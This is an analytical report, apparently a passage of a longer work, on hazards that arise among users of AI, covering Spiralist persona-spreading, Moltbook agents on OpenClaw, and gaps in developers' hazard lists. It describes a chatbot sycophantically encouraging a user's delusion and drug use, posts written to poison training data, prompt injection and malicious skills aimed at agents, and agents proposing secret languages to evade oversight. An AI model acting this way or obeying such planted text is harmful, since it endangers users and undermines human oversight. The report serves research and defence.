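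Some users may have been playing. Lopez considered calling the plans for replacing human civilisation live-action role-play because they were so unrealistic, but found their tone too serious. Play can also turn into belief. One of Moore and colleagues' participants started out using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Another user, quoted by CivAI, believed for six months that a chatbot might be conscious. After a newer model challenged the story, the user confronted the first chatbot, which replied that it had been trying to please. That reply isn't reliable evidence either, since a sycophantic chatbot may also agree with a user who accuses it.

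The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes an internet subculture that regards AI as a conscious source of deeper truth. Religion explains more of the group's behaviour than play does, since members had shared symbols, special titles and a duty to spread the message. According to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*, Lopez rejected the word "cult" because the AI systems weren't coordinating and people were organising themselves around them. The group had no leader giving orders, and Gizmodo thought most members were looking for community. The University of Groningen's *Is AI a religion?* proposes "prompted religion" as a category and discusses AI-generated images of dead public figures with Jesus, so people also use these tools within faiths they already hold.

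These explanations fit different stages. GPT-4o's tendencies best explain why unrelated users met similar characters, while belief, altruism and the wish for company explain why they told others. The parasite comparison also gives a reason to expect the most widely spread texts to be those that best prompt people to copy them, whether or not they help readers.

### Posts as training data

Many of the manifestos were also explicitly written for future AI models. Their writers hoped that AI companies would collect the posts as training data and that later models would learn Spiralism from them. *Persona Parasitology* points out that models could learn it this way even if nobody intended it, and cites research suggesting that the amount of text needed to influence a model doesn't grow with the size of its training data. If so, a few thousand posts might have an effect even among trillions of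 words. Lopez advises companies to remove such posts before training.

In one test, Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight Google model. Its training data ended in August 2024, months before the first Spiralist posts, so training on those posts can't be necessary to produce the behaviour. The themes may come from older mystical writing and science fiction, which any large collection of text contains.

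The posts might still make the behaviour appear sooner, or with less encouragement from the user, so the test doesn't show that they are harmless. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a small model, one with the posts and one without, and count how often each claims to have awakened in the same conversations. Companies that filter out the posts would need to avoid removing warnings and accounts of recovery, which use the same words.

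### The Human Line Project

People who have suffered emotional harm from AI have also formed a non-profit community, the Human Line Project. It had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by the time *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* appeared in February 2026. The paper describes one such spiral, in which Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

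The project's cases only partly overlap with Lopez's. Many people who develop delusions while using a chatbot never try to spread a persona, and many who do spread one are not delusional in a medical sense. Like Lopez's search, the project's list can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, because people come to the project after something has gone wrong.

The project has nonetheless made research possible. AI companies hold the conversations but rarely share them, and few people would give a stranger months of private messages. With members' consent, the project removed identifying details from their logs and passed them to Moore and colleagues, who also found participants through a survey and some referrals from journalists. The researchers interviewed many of the same people and found that their accounts agreed with the logs. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and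 colleagues, 2026) is a related study based on interviews with people who had felt detached from reality after using chatbots.

A support group can also offer contact with people who once held similar beliefs and gave them up, which a Spiralist forum usually doesn't. Lopez found that users most often recovered after catching the chatbot in an obvious lie. One recovered user publicly apologised for earlier posts and asked readers to be patient with others still going through it. Ridicule seems to work badly. One user quoted by CivAI had been bullied on a general ChatGPT forum and now spoke to almost nobody except AI. Moore and colleagues didn't test whether joining the Human Line Project speeds recovery, and people willing to join may already have begun to doubt what the chatbot told them.

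## Moltbook, a social network for users' AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as answering email or buying a ticket. In early 2026, people who ran agents on their own computers began signing them up to Moltbook, a forum much like Reddit where agents post and people are meant only to watch. Users who spread personas on Reddit had copied and pasted messages between chatbots, but agents on Moltbook could read and answer one another's posts on their own.

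Many of these owners may never have communicated with each other, but their agents still exposed them to risks from one another. An agent with access to its owner's files and accounts was reading text from thousands of strangers and might act on it.

### OpenClaw and the forum

Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, where it can open and change files, and it connects to messaging apps such as Signal and Discord. It relies on other companies' language models. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) lists Claude, ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek among the options.

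Owners shape an agent's behaviour with text files. One sets its personality and principles, another stores its memories, and a third, the "heartbeat" file, lists tasks for the agent to repeat without further instructions. Owners can also install "skills", add-ons containing instructions for a particular job, which they share on a marketplace called ClawHub.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he installed OpenClaw on a new computer, described the forum he wanted, and soon had a working prototype. He later wrote that he "didn't write a single line of code". Owners told their agents to join. Willison reproduced the text that the site suggested adding to the heartbeat file. It had the agent fetch a page from Moltbook at intervals of four hours or more and follow the instructions on it.

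Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within days and 2,852,409 by 3 March, when Wieczorek also recorded about 1.8 million posts and 12.1 million comments. Far fewer people were involved. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, found about 17,000 owners behind the first 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped an owner from registering thousands more with a short script.

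### What the posts were about

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public dataset of 122,438 posts collected by 4 February, a week after the launch. The researchers kept the 106,136 English posts with titles of more than one word. Software sorted the titles by meaning into 150 clusters. Two of the researchers then examined keywords and sample posts from each cluster and grouped the clusters into six themes.

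| Theme | Share of posts | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and identity | 30.9% | Whether an agent remains the same after losing its memory |
| Software infrastructure | 22.0% | Failed logins, scheduled tasks, memory storage |
| Economic activity | 18.0% | New cryptocurrencies, trading signals |
| Community greetings and customs | 15.7% | Introductions, lobster emoji |
| Security | 8.0% | Warnings about malicious add-ons |
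| Helping people | 5.4% | Offers of practical or emotional support |

The researchers sorted posts by title alone, and an account that posted a thousand times counted a thousand times. Their reference to agents' "existential anxiety" also goes further than the data support. Agents could write about consciousness because language models are trained on a lot of science fiction and philosophy, and because OpenClaw's standard personality file includes an instruction to have opinions. The 31% shows that consciousness was a popular subject, but it isn't evidence that any agent was conscious or worried about it.

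There was less conversation than the totals suggest. The median post received two comments, although one received 20,209. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers a much longer period, found that a few accounts and posts attracted most of the activity, as on human forums, but that upvotes did not grow in proportion to a discussion's size.

### How much did people write or steer?

Moltbook had no way to check that a post came from an agent, and anyone could publish one with a simple command. Within days of its launch, agents on the site appeared to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and begun inventing a secret language, which some observers took as a sign of machines organising themselves. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people had staged some of the most viral moments, including the call for a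 secret language.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat file should post at regular intervals, while an owner who prompts it by hand will make the intervals less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so an account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

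Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range, 54.8% in the human-influenced range, and the rest in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them, and none clearly came from an autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

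A 44-hour shutdown provided a test of the method because Moltbook reset every agent's login, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write or prompt every post.

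The timing measure can also mislead because an autonomous agent will look irregular if its owner switches off the laptop it runs on at night, while a person's script can post at regular intervals. Moltbook's shutdown could also distort the scores. An agent with 19 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours would score about 1.45, well inside the human-influenced range, so the results depend on how the calculation treats that gap. Promotional wording and other signs of human prompting in the posts did not match the timing categories, so they don't independently support those categories.

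There is also evidence of real automation. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that had posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. No person would do that by hand, but a simple spam program could, without an agent choosing what to write. Some posts seem to draw on agents' ordinary work. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes a popular post in Chinese about an agent that kept losing its earlier memories and had registered a second account after forgetting the first. An agent that reminded an Indonesian family to pray also commented on the site.

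Most likely, language models wrote much of the text, while people often chose the subject, the agent's personality or when it posted. The viral posts are therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. Who wrote a post matters less for security, since a malicious instruction can harm an agent's owner whether a person or another agent posted it.

### Exposed logins

On 31 January, 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Wiz found the same flaw independently. The database exposed 1.5 million login tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of these conversations contained keys to the owners' OpenAI accounts. Another table held 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a planned product.

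Wiz could also change other accounts' posts, and edited one to prove it. Moltbook fixed the faults in about three hours with Wiz's help, and Wiz deleted the data it had collected. Wiz's report documents that the data was exposed, but not that criminals stole it.

Any website can have a badly configured database, but Moltbook's community increased the possible damage because so many people had connected their agents to the same place. One mistake exposed all of their agents' logins, as well as keys to unrelated services that agents had passed to one another.

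### Malicious add-ons

The add-ons on ClawHub caused clearer harm. Koi Security audited 2,857 of them and found 341 malicious ones, according to The Hacker News (2026). All but six belonged to one campaign, which told users to install a supposedly necessary program that stole data from Apple computers. Investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to 12 accounts by 5 February, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), and one account had posted 677 of them. The add-ons collected saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

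The attackers relied on users sharing add-ons and helping one another choose them. They gave their own add-ons names like those of popular ones and inflated the ratings and download counts. Publishing an add-on required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

Nobody knows exactly how many add-ons were malicious. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of those it analysed from the first few weeks were, according to Unit 42, the research arm of a security company. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of agent add-ons, confirmed only 76 malicious ones by hand, but its researchers didn't have time to check everything their software had flagged. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes an analysis in which three programs scanned 67,453 submissions. Of the add-ons flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one program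 and 0.69% by all three.

These figures count files, in some cases including copies of the same file. They show that criminals distributed working tools for theft through the marketplace, but not how many owners lost money or data.

### Hostile posts and feared attacks

Agents could also encounter malicious instructions on the forum itself. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days. The model labelled 18.28% as harmful, but most of these were in a "manipulative" category, which covered tactics such as flattery and appeals to fear and was where human reviewers disagreed with the labels most often. The 1.48% (3,378 posts) labelled malicious is the more reliable figure because a security expert also reviewed posts of this type. Some malicious posts asked agents for passwords or told them to run commands on their owners'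 computers, and others promoted untrusted add-ons.

Such posts appeared among ordinary discussions of trading and software, so an agent couldn't avoid them by staying out of a few bad forums. Spammers also flooded the site, at one point with about 5,000 posts in a minute. 10a Labs counted the posts but not the agents that obeyed them, so the damage the posts did is unknown.

Some of the worst outcomes people feared are not known to have happened. Willison worried that someone who took over the website could send new instructions to every agent that fetched its page. The database fault created a similar risk, because an intruder could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents would read, but Wiz does not report that anyone did.

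Another fear was that agents would spread a hostile instruction by repeating it to one another. Li's figures suggest this would be hard within a conversation. In threads that people started, the measured features of the original post faded with a half-life of 0.58 replies, so about 30% remained after one reply and 9% after two. An instruction that made agents publish new posts might spread further.

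The evidence for secret coordination is even weaker. More than 500 posts proposed new languages for agents, some of them meant to evade human oversight, but getting thousands of agents to use a new language is much harder than proposing one.

### What the models' system cards covered

No single release document covered Moltbook, because owners chose among several companies' models and none of those companies had built OpenClaw or the forum. Still, developers had examined parts of the problem. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It also described conversations between two copies of the model, which usually turned to consciousness and then to spiritual themes, so the most common subject on Moltbook should not have surprised Anthropic.

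Those tests did not include what made Moltbook risky, which was that agents belonging to many different people met in a public place and could pass on instructions, add-ons and their owners' keys. The prompt-injection tests involved an attacker and an agent, and the conversations took place between copies of one model in a closed setting.

Moltbook was a new kind of forum, but there were precedents for much of what went wrong there. Criminals had long hidden malware in app stores and shared code libraries, and Stanford researchers had put 25 agents together in a simulated town in 2023. A developer could have described agents with different owners exchanging messages without predicting a version of Reddit built for them. Two days after Moltbook opened, one of OpenClaw's maintainers warned on Discord that the program was far too dangerous for people who couldn't use a command line. But even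 a skilled owner could install a well-disguised malicious add-on.

### After the first months

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and announced that a foundation would look after OpenClaw. On 10 March, Meta said it was buying Moltbook and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, who joined its Superintelligence Labs. The Associated Press's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the price.

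In February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle to keep humans from posting, but anyone could get past it by giving it to a language model. The site remains open, although its rapid growth has ended. By 6 June it listed 2,895,874 agents, only 1.5% more than in early March, and had verified the owners of 206,839 of them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, revised in October, counted about 185,000 active agents, which had produced more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

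OpenClaw has continued to develop separately. In March, Chinese authorities restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks because of security concerns. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, was easier to install, but its sandbox, a protected area for running untrusted code, was still off by default.

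## Could these hazards have been listed before release?

No developer document in this table names a hazard that arises between users, though most name a related hazard for a single user.

| Case and model | What the document named | What it left out | What the group added | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak forums (ChatGPT, November 2022) | Forbidden uses such as fraud and malware | Users passing on wordings that work | More people searching, and a lasting collection | Researchers, within weeks |
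| Civitai (Stable Diffusion, August 2022) | Impersonation without consent | Adapters and a place to trade them | Tens of thousands of reusable likenesses | Journalists, by late 2023 |
| Altered language models (LLaMA, February 2023) | False, biased or offensive text | Altered copies passed between users | Copies that outlast the original | Two senators, three months after the leak; researchers counted the copies about two years later |
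| r/MyBoyfriendIsAI (GPT-4o, May 2024) | Emotional reliance | Companion users helping one another | Reassurance, and ways round limits on attachment | Researchers, after more than a year |
| #keep4o (GPT-4o, May 2024) | Emotional reliance | Distress and protest over a withdrawal | Pressure that brought the model back | OpenAI, within days of the withdrawal |
| Spiral personas (GPT-4o update, March 2025) | Sycophancy, in OpenAI's behaviour guidelines | Users spreading a persona | Seed prompts, forums and an audience | Adele Lopez, after almost six months |
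| Moltbook (Claude Opus 4 and other models) | Prompt injection by an attacker | Agents with different owners meeting in public | One place from which to attack many owners | An OpenClaw maintainer, two days after the site opened |

The delays follow a rough pattern, though some people may have noticed the hazards earlier without publishing anything. Outsiders spoke up within days or weeks when a group attacked a product or put passwords at risk, but took a year or more to document the fake pictures and the companion forum, where the people at risk were private individuals.

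The cases fall into four grades, according to how close the developer came to naming the hazard:

- Named outright, including the group: none of the seven.
- Named only for single users: the jailbreak forums, Civitai, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and Moltbook.
- Not named, but nameable from precedent: the altered copies of LLaMA, the campaign for GPT-4o and the spread of personas.
- Not describable at the time: no whole case, but perhaps parts of three. Nobody had seen a public exchange for likenesses, a persona that users carried between companies' models, or a forum for other people's agents.

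Ontological uncertainty, in Lane and Maxfield's sense, would excuse only the gaps in the last grade.

### The argument that nobody could have listed them

A developer could defend all the gaps with this argument:

1. A hazard analysis covers only the entities in its description of the system.
2. Analysts can describe only what they can conceive.
3. When the developer released the model, these groups and their practices did not exist.
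4. So no analyst could have listed the hazards that they created.

People can conceive of things that don't exist yet. Engineers, for example, analyse the hazards of a nuclear plant before it is built. So the fact that user communities didn't exist before a model's release doesn't show that their hazards couldn't have been listed. That would follow only if nobody could have conceived of those communities beforehand.

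Premise 1 describes the method correctly, but analysts choose what to include in the system description. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers partly control. A developer controls several things that affect a user forum, even if the forum itself is run by strangers and seems to fall outside that boundary. These include how quickly the developer blocks a jailbreak, whether a chatbot remembers earlier chats, and how much notice users get before the developer retires a model. An analyst who includes those controls has a reason to ask how users, as a group, will respond to them.

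A hazard table only needs to list the kinds of groups that might form. In early 2024, no analyst could have named r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, but any analyst who knew about Replika could have listed "a forum for people in love with the chatbot".

The economist Ulrich Witt (2009), in *Propositions about novelty*, distinguishes what is new to one group from what is new to everyone. In 1703 August the Strong of Saxony locked up the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger, hoping to get gold. Six years later Böttger had instead found out how to make white porcelain, which nobody in Saxony had expected but people in China had known how to make since ancient times. Users who shared ways around a product's restrictions were new to chatbot developers in the same limited sense, since phone makers had faced them for years.

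Witt also holds that new ideas come from recombining old ones that have something in common. For example, kiosks sold convenience goods and petrol stations sold fuel, but both stayed open late. Combining them gives a petrol station that sells convenience goods, which later became a common business. An analyst could have made a similar combination in 2022. Phone owners and chatbot users both dislike restrictions, and phone owners share ways round them on forums, so chatbot users might do the same.

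The same account gives the developer a better defence. Combinations are easy to produce, but someone must then see which of them mean anything, and Witt doubts that anyone can limit the results of that step beforehand. Nobody can list every outcome for user groups and know what each would mean, as a player can with the 13,983,816 possible outcomes of a lottery that draws six balls from 49.

Even so, analysts can sometimes estimate the chance of a surprise without knowing what it will be. Witt discusses Zabell's calculation of the probability that the next organism found will belong to an unknown species. Similarly, if 5 of a developer's last 20 releases had attracted a kind of group it had not listed, the developer might estimate the chance of this happening with its next release at about one in four and keep some staff free to respond.

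Premise 3 is true of the particular groups but mostly false of the kinds of groups they belong to. Replika users had already been meeting on Reddit for seven years when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and people were altering open language models a year before the LLaMA leak.

Developers could foresee a type of hazard and still be unable to predict its form or scale. *Types of Technological Innovation in the Face of Uncertainty* (Chiffi, Moroni and Zanetti, 2022) argues that predictions about new technology are almost always unjustified and wrong, and recommends thinking through several scenarios instead. It also describes "structural" uncertainty, about what options people will have and how far ahead to look, which it says cannot be expressed as a probability. In August 2022, Stable Diffusion's developers could have written a scenario in which hobbyists traded files of women's likenesses, but they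 had no sound way to tell whether there would be 300 of these files or 30,000.

### Precedents in games, piracy and eating disorders

Players have altered commercial games and shared the results for decades, a hobby called modding. The shooting game Counter-Strike began in 1999 as a mod of Half-Life. In 2005 a hobbyist released a mod for Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas that unlocked a sex scene the makers had disabled but left in the game's files. The American ratings board then changed the game's rating to adults only. This is a close precedent for uncensored language models, because developers who train a model to refuse also suppress an ability without deleting it.

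Pirated software and films are a precedent for copies that outlast deletion. In 2006, Swedish police seized the servers of The Pirate Bay, a site for finding torrents, but it was back online within days. Anyone who knew this could have expected LLaMA's weights to stay available once someone shared them by torrent.

There was even a written warning about the trade in likenesses. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) gave celebrity faces stitched into pornographic videos as an example of how people could later misuse research on image generation. It recommended judging a line of research by the family of models and methods likely to follow, because a single paper can look harmless. An analyst applying this advice to Stable Diffusion in 2022 would have had to consider what users would build on it.

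Forums that promote eating disorders are a precedent for groups whose members support one another in something harmful, though the comparison with companion forums is imperfect because many companion users report being better off. In 2016 Chancellor, Lin and De Choudhury published a study of pro-eating-disorder posts that social media sites had taken down. Its title begins "This Post Will Just Get Taken Down", so some members apparently expected moderators to act and posted anyway. In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) cite the study among others on behaviour that designers of online communities struggle to anticipate, and they tried to help designers by simulating that behaviour.

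### Simulated communities

A designer using the program SimReddit describes a planned forum's purpose, its rules and about ten imaginary members. The language model GPT-3 expands these to a thousand members and writes their posts and replies. The designer can add a troll, test a moderator's response to it, or rerun a conversation to see how else it might go.

To test realism, Park and colleagues simulated 50 real subreddits that had opened after GPT-3's release, so the model could not have learned from them. Fifty people compared pairs of conversations, one real and one generated, and mistook the generated one for the real one 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When paid workers wrote the fake conversations, a separate group of judges was wrong only 32% of the time.

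Sixteen people who had designed or moderated online groups also tried the program, and 15 changed their plans afterwards. One, who was planning a forum on international affairs, read an invented post about Russian troops in Ukraine and realised that organised trolls could take over the discussion.

One result of the realism test bears directly on premise 2. GPT-3's training data contained nothing about COVID-19, and when asked what it was, the model described a constitutional amendment. Yet in a simulated forum about COVID vaccines, it generated a member who urged others to drop vaccines altogether, as some people on real forums did. The word "vaccination" in the forum's description gave the model enough context. The description of "covidlonghaulers", a forum for people with lasting symptoms, contained no such clue, and the model's posts made little sense. The program could therefore predict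 trouble around something new if that thing belonged to a familiar kind.

*Social Simulacra* appeared three months before ChatGPT and used an OpenAI model, so OpenAI could have simulated a forum of chatbot users. But someone has to supply the forum's purpose, and an analyst who typed in "getting round the chatbot's refusals" would already have thought of the hazard. The simulation might then have shown what members would share or how they would react to a ban, though it would not have revealed a kind of group that nobody had considered.

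The 41% also measures how convincing short conversations looked, and nobody checked whether the simulated problems later occurred on the real forums. Park and colleagues wrote that their method "will not predict the future" and warned that a designer who has seen many simulated problems may wrongly conclude there are no others.

Later researchers have called for stricter checks on simulations. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested several ways of imitating users of X in English and German. They concluded that researchers should check a simulation against real behaviour in the setting for which they built it. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports that language models can generate realistic group discussions, but also calls for checks on whether the group as a whole behaves as people do. Before a model's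 release, its user community doesn't exist yet, so an analyst can only test the method on older communities.

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used LLM agents to simulate a technology forum on Voat, a rival to Reddit. It points out that models trained to behave well tend to be polite and agree with one another, so they are poor at imitating quarrels and rule-breaking. That is a serious weakness in a tool for finding hazards, and developers might need less restricted models to get useful results.

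Simulation can also filter out new kinds of hazards. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), judges score scenarios of AI harm from 1 to 5 for severity, the number of people affected and plausibility by 2029. Scenarios that need technology that doesn't exist get the lowest plausibility score. This keeps out fantastical scenarios, but in 2024 it would have lowered the score of one describing Moltbook, because nobody had yet written the program that most of its agents ran on.

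### Predicted harms and recorded incidents

Developers do not seem to be good at predicting harm in general, so the seven gaps may not be exceptions. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and found that only 64,116 had a section on risks. In 52,983 of those, the uploader had left the site's template in place. The remaining cards that said something substantive contained 37,401 mentions of risks, many copied from other cards.

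The researchers compared these mentions with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 real incidents, mostly known from news reports.

| Type of harm | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
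| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers mostly wrote about biased or toxic output (44%) and technical failures (37%). These made up 27% and 24% of the incidents, so the worries were reasonable. The biggest gap was in malicious use, especially fraud and manipulation. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers and researchers missed such harms because the harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

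The figures are only indirect evidence about prediction, because the study compared shares of three lists and did not match each card with what later happened to that model. A developer who named the right hazard once would hardly affect the 4%. GPT-4o also did most of the sorting, though the researchers checked samples by hand. The categories don't separate what groups do from what single users do.

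News reports are also a poor record of some harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident records over-represent sudden, newsworthy events compared with harms that build up slowly or in private. Dependence on a chatbot usually develops slowly and in private, so the 2% figure for overreliance may be too low, and the researchers who gave the subject more attention may have been right to do so.

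OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) directly compares the misuse the company expected with what it saw in almost two years of offering GPT-3 through an API. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse the model in a much wider range of ways, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

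OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, but this safeguard was misdirected. A pilot study later found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules.

OpenAI gave no figures for each kind of misuse, so outsiders can't judge how far off its forecasts were. But when it published this account, eight months before ChatGPT, it already knew that users role-played forbidden scenes and that its earlier list of misuses had been incomplete. It therefore had good reason to expect more kinds of misuse it hadn't listed, even if it couldn't name them.

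### Problems with a longer list

If OpenAI had added the line "users will organise" to its documents in 2022, it would have been right but almost useless, because no test or control follows from it. Rao and colleagues found a real entry of this sort, "outputs realistic faces", on the model card of a video-generating model. The entry covers fraud, fake pornography and harmless films equally well.

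Software that suggests hazards has the same problem. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that shows people building AI applications how others might use or misuse those applications. It suggested, for example, that scammers could use a mathematics tutor to explain investment schemes to victims. Some participants found this useful, and others found it far-fetched. Several also complained that the tool listed harms but no ways to prevent them.

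An analyst can fix a vague entry by stating what the group would do to a particular safeguard. "Users will organise" could become "when we block a jailbreak, users who share their attempts will replace it much faster than users who work alone". A company could test this before release by putting 100 testers in a shared chat room, having another 100 work separately, blocking each jailbreak as it appears and timing the replacements. The difference between the two groups' times would measure the community hazard, but would probably underestimate it, since a small group of hired testers lacks the variety of a large forum.

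Hindsight is a more serious problem, because all seven cases became well known. Reasoning from precedent also produces false alarms. OpenAI's early focus on long propaganda articles rested on sound precedents, and people who were alarmed when agents on Moltbook proposed secret languages could point to many precedents in science fiction.

The warning about celebrity faces and the study of grieving Replika users both came out before the models in question, which gives some protection against hindsight bias. But they were chosen afterwards from the predictions that came true, and an unknown number of others didn't. To measure how useful precedent is, researchers would have to collect all the predictions about user groups made before a set of releases and count the failures too.

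The number of conceivable groups is also unlimited. Witt argues that a finite stock of ideas can yield an endlessly growing number of new ones, since each new idea can be combined with others. Even if users could share only ten kinds of thing, for ten reasons, in ten kinds of place, there would be 1,000 combinations. An analyst spending half a day on each would need about two working years.

The analyst can save most of that time by sorting groups by their effect on the safeguards. Members may share a way to bypass a control, keep something available after the developer has withdrawn it, draw new people into a harmful practice, or gather many people's secrets in one place. These four effects cover the main hazards in all seven cases. The list comes from looking back at those cases, so the next group may do something else.

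### Imagination, method or incentive

The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) described many recorded incidents as "failures of imagination, or failures of representation", meaning that more diverse teams might have foreseen them. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) adds that people who don't know about past harms fail to imagine similar ones. It cites a survey about fairness in machine learning in which more than half of the respondents had found serious problems only after release.

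This explanation suggests that showing developers what went wrong before would be an easy remedy. Farsight already looks up news of incidents that resemble an application, and *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents by how closely their technical features, operation and users match those of a new product. Such tools might well have pointed an analyst assessing GPT-4o to the earlier incidents with Replika, but they would help less with a harm that nobody had reported.

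But a lack of imagination can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI did imagine people becoming attached to GPT-4o, though it considered only individual users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that most assessments still test models in isolation, and that few go beyond basic red-teaming to involve representative numbers of people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that structured methods for anticipating risk are common in other fields but not yet widely used for AI. Even an inventive analyst will miss what happens between users if the method always starts with one user and one model.

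There is less evidence about incentives, since companies rarely publish their internal discussions. A developer that names a hazard may be asked why it released the model anyway. User communities can also be good for business, and Meta encouraged people to modify Llama 2. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o after some testers had raised doubts, so better foresight would not have prevented that release.

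The method developers used to list hazards is probably the main reason they left out user groups, because the same omission appears in documents from a small image-model team, Meta and OpenAI, which had different motives and resources. Incentives may better explain why the omission lasted. By the time OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, jailbreak forums had been in the news for well over a year, and adding a row about user groups would have taken very little work.

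### Safety claims that can lapse

Since no list can be complete, a developer needs a way to find out that its list was wrong. One approach builds on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes down what the argument assumes about users and watches for signs that an assumption has failed. If one has, the developer stops relying on the argument until someone has investigated the failure.

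Engineers who work on automated vehicles have developed this idea furthest. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats a breached safety indicator as a signal that the safety argument may need updating, and says that a vehicle on the road should always have a valid one. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a breach immediately refutes the claim that depends on the indicator.

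AI developers are further behind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when developers should update their arguments after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that work on safety cases for AI alignment neglects the rest of a system's life, and contrasts this with military practice, where equipment is reassessed until it is retired. A review of companies' policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave one company half marks because the company acknowledged that safety cases depend on many assumptions but did not spell them out.

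*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what a robot developer should specify for each condition it monitors, and the list also works for a chatbot. In this invented example, a company that hosts a chatbot claims that its tests with single users are a fair guide to how people will use the model.

| To specify | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Users mostly write their own prompts |
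| Signal | The number of accounts that paste the same long, unusual passage into a chat, counted daily over the past week |
| Threshold | 2 accounts in every 100,000 for any one passage |
| Response | The claim lapses; within 48 hours, staff read the passage and test the model with it |
| Authority | A safety manager who doesn't report to the product team |

In the first week, the chatbot has 10 million active accounts, and 100 of them (1 in 100,000) paste the most common passage. Two months later, 300 out of 20 million accounts paste it, so the number has tripled but the rate has risen only to 1.5 in 100,000. The following week, 500 accounts paste it, which raises the rate to 2.5 in 100,000, and the claim lapses. Staff find that the passage is a jailbreak, block it, and repeat their tests with users who share prompts. If the passage had been a recipe planner, they would have noted this and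 restored the claim.

The company uses a rate because a growing service will have more incidents of every kind. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) illustrates this with chatbots and self-harm, where analysts who ignored the growth in use could wrongly conclude from a rise in incidents that the chatbots had become more dangerous. But a rate can hide a growing number of victims, so the company should also set a limit on the total.

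This signal doesn't require anyone to predict the group. It would detect a jailbreak, a seed prompt or something with no name yet, because all of them break the assumption that users write their own prompts. But it could easily have missed Spiralism. The rough estimate of one case for every 50,000 users is 2 in 100,000 for all the personas together. Any single seed prompt would have been far below the threshold, and most personas appeared without one. A lower threshold would catch more, but it would also give staff too many homework questions and viral jokes to review.

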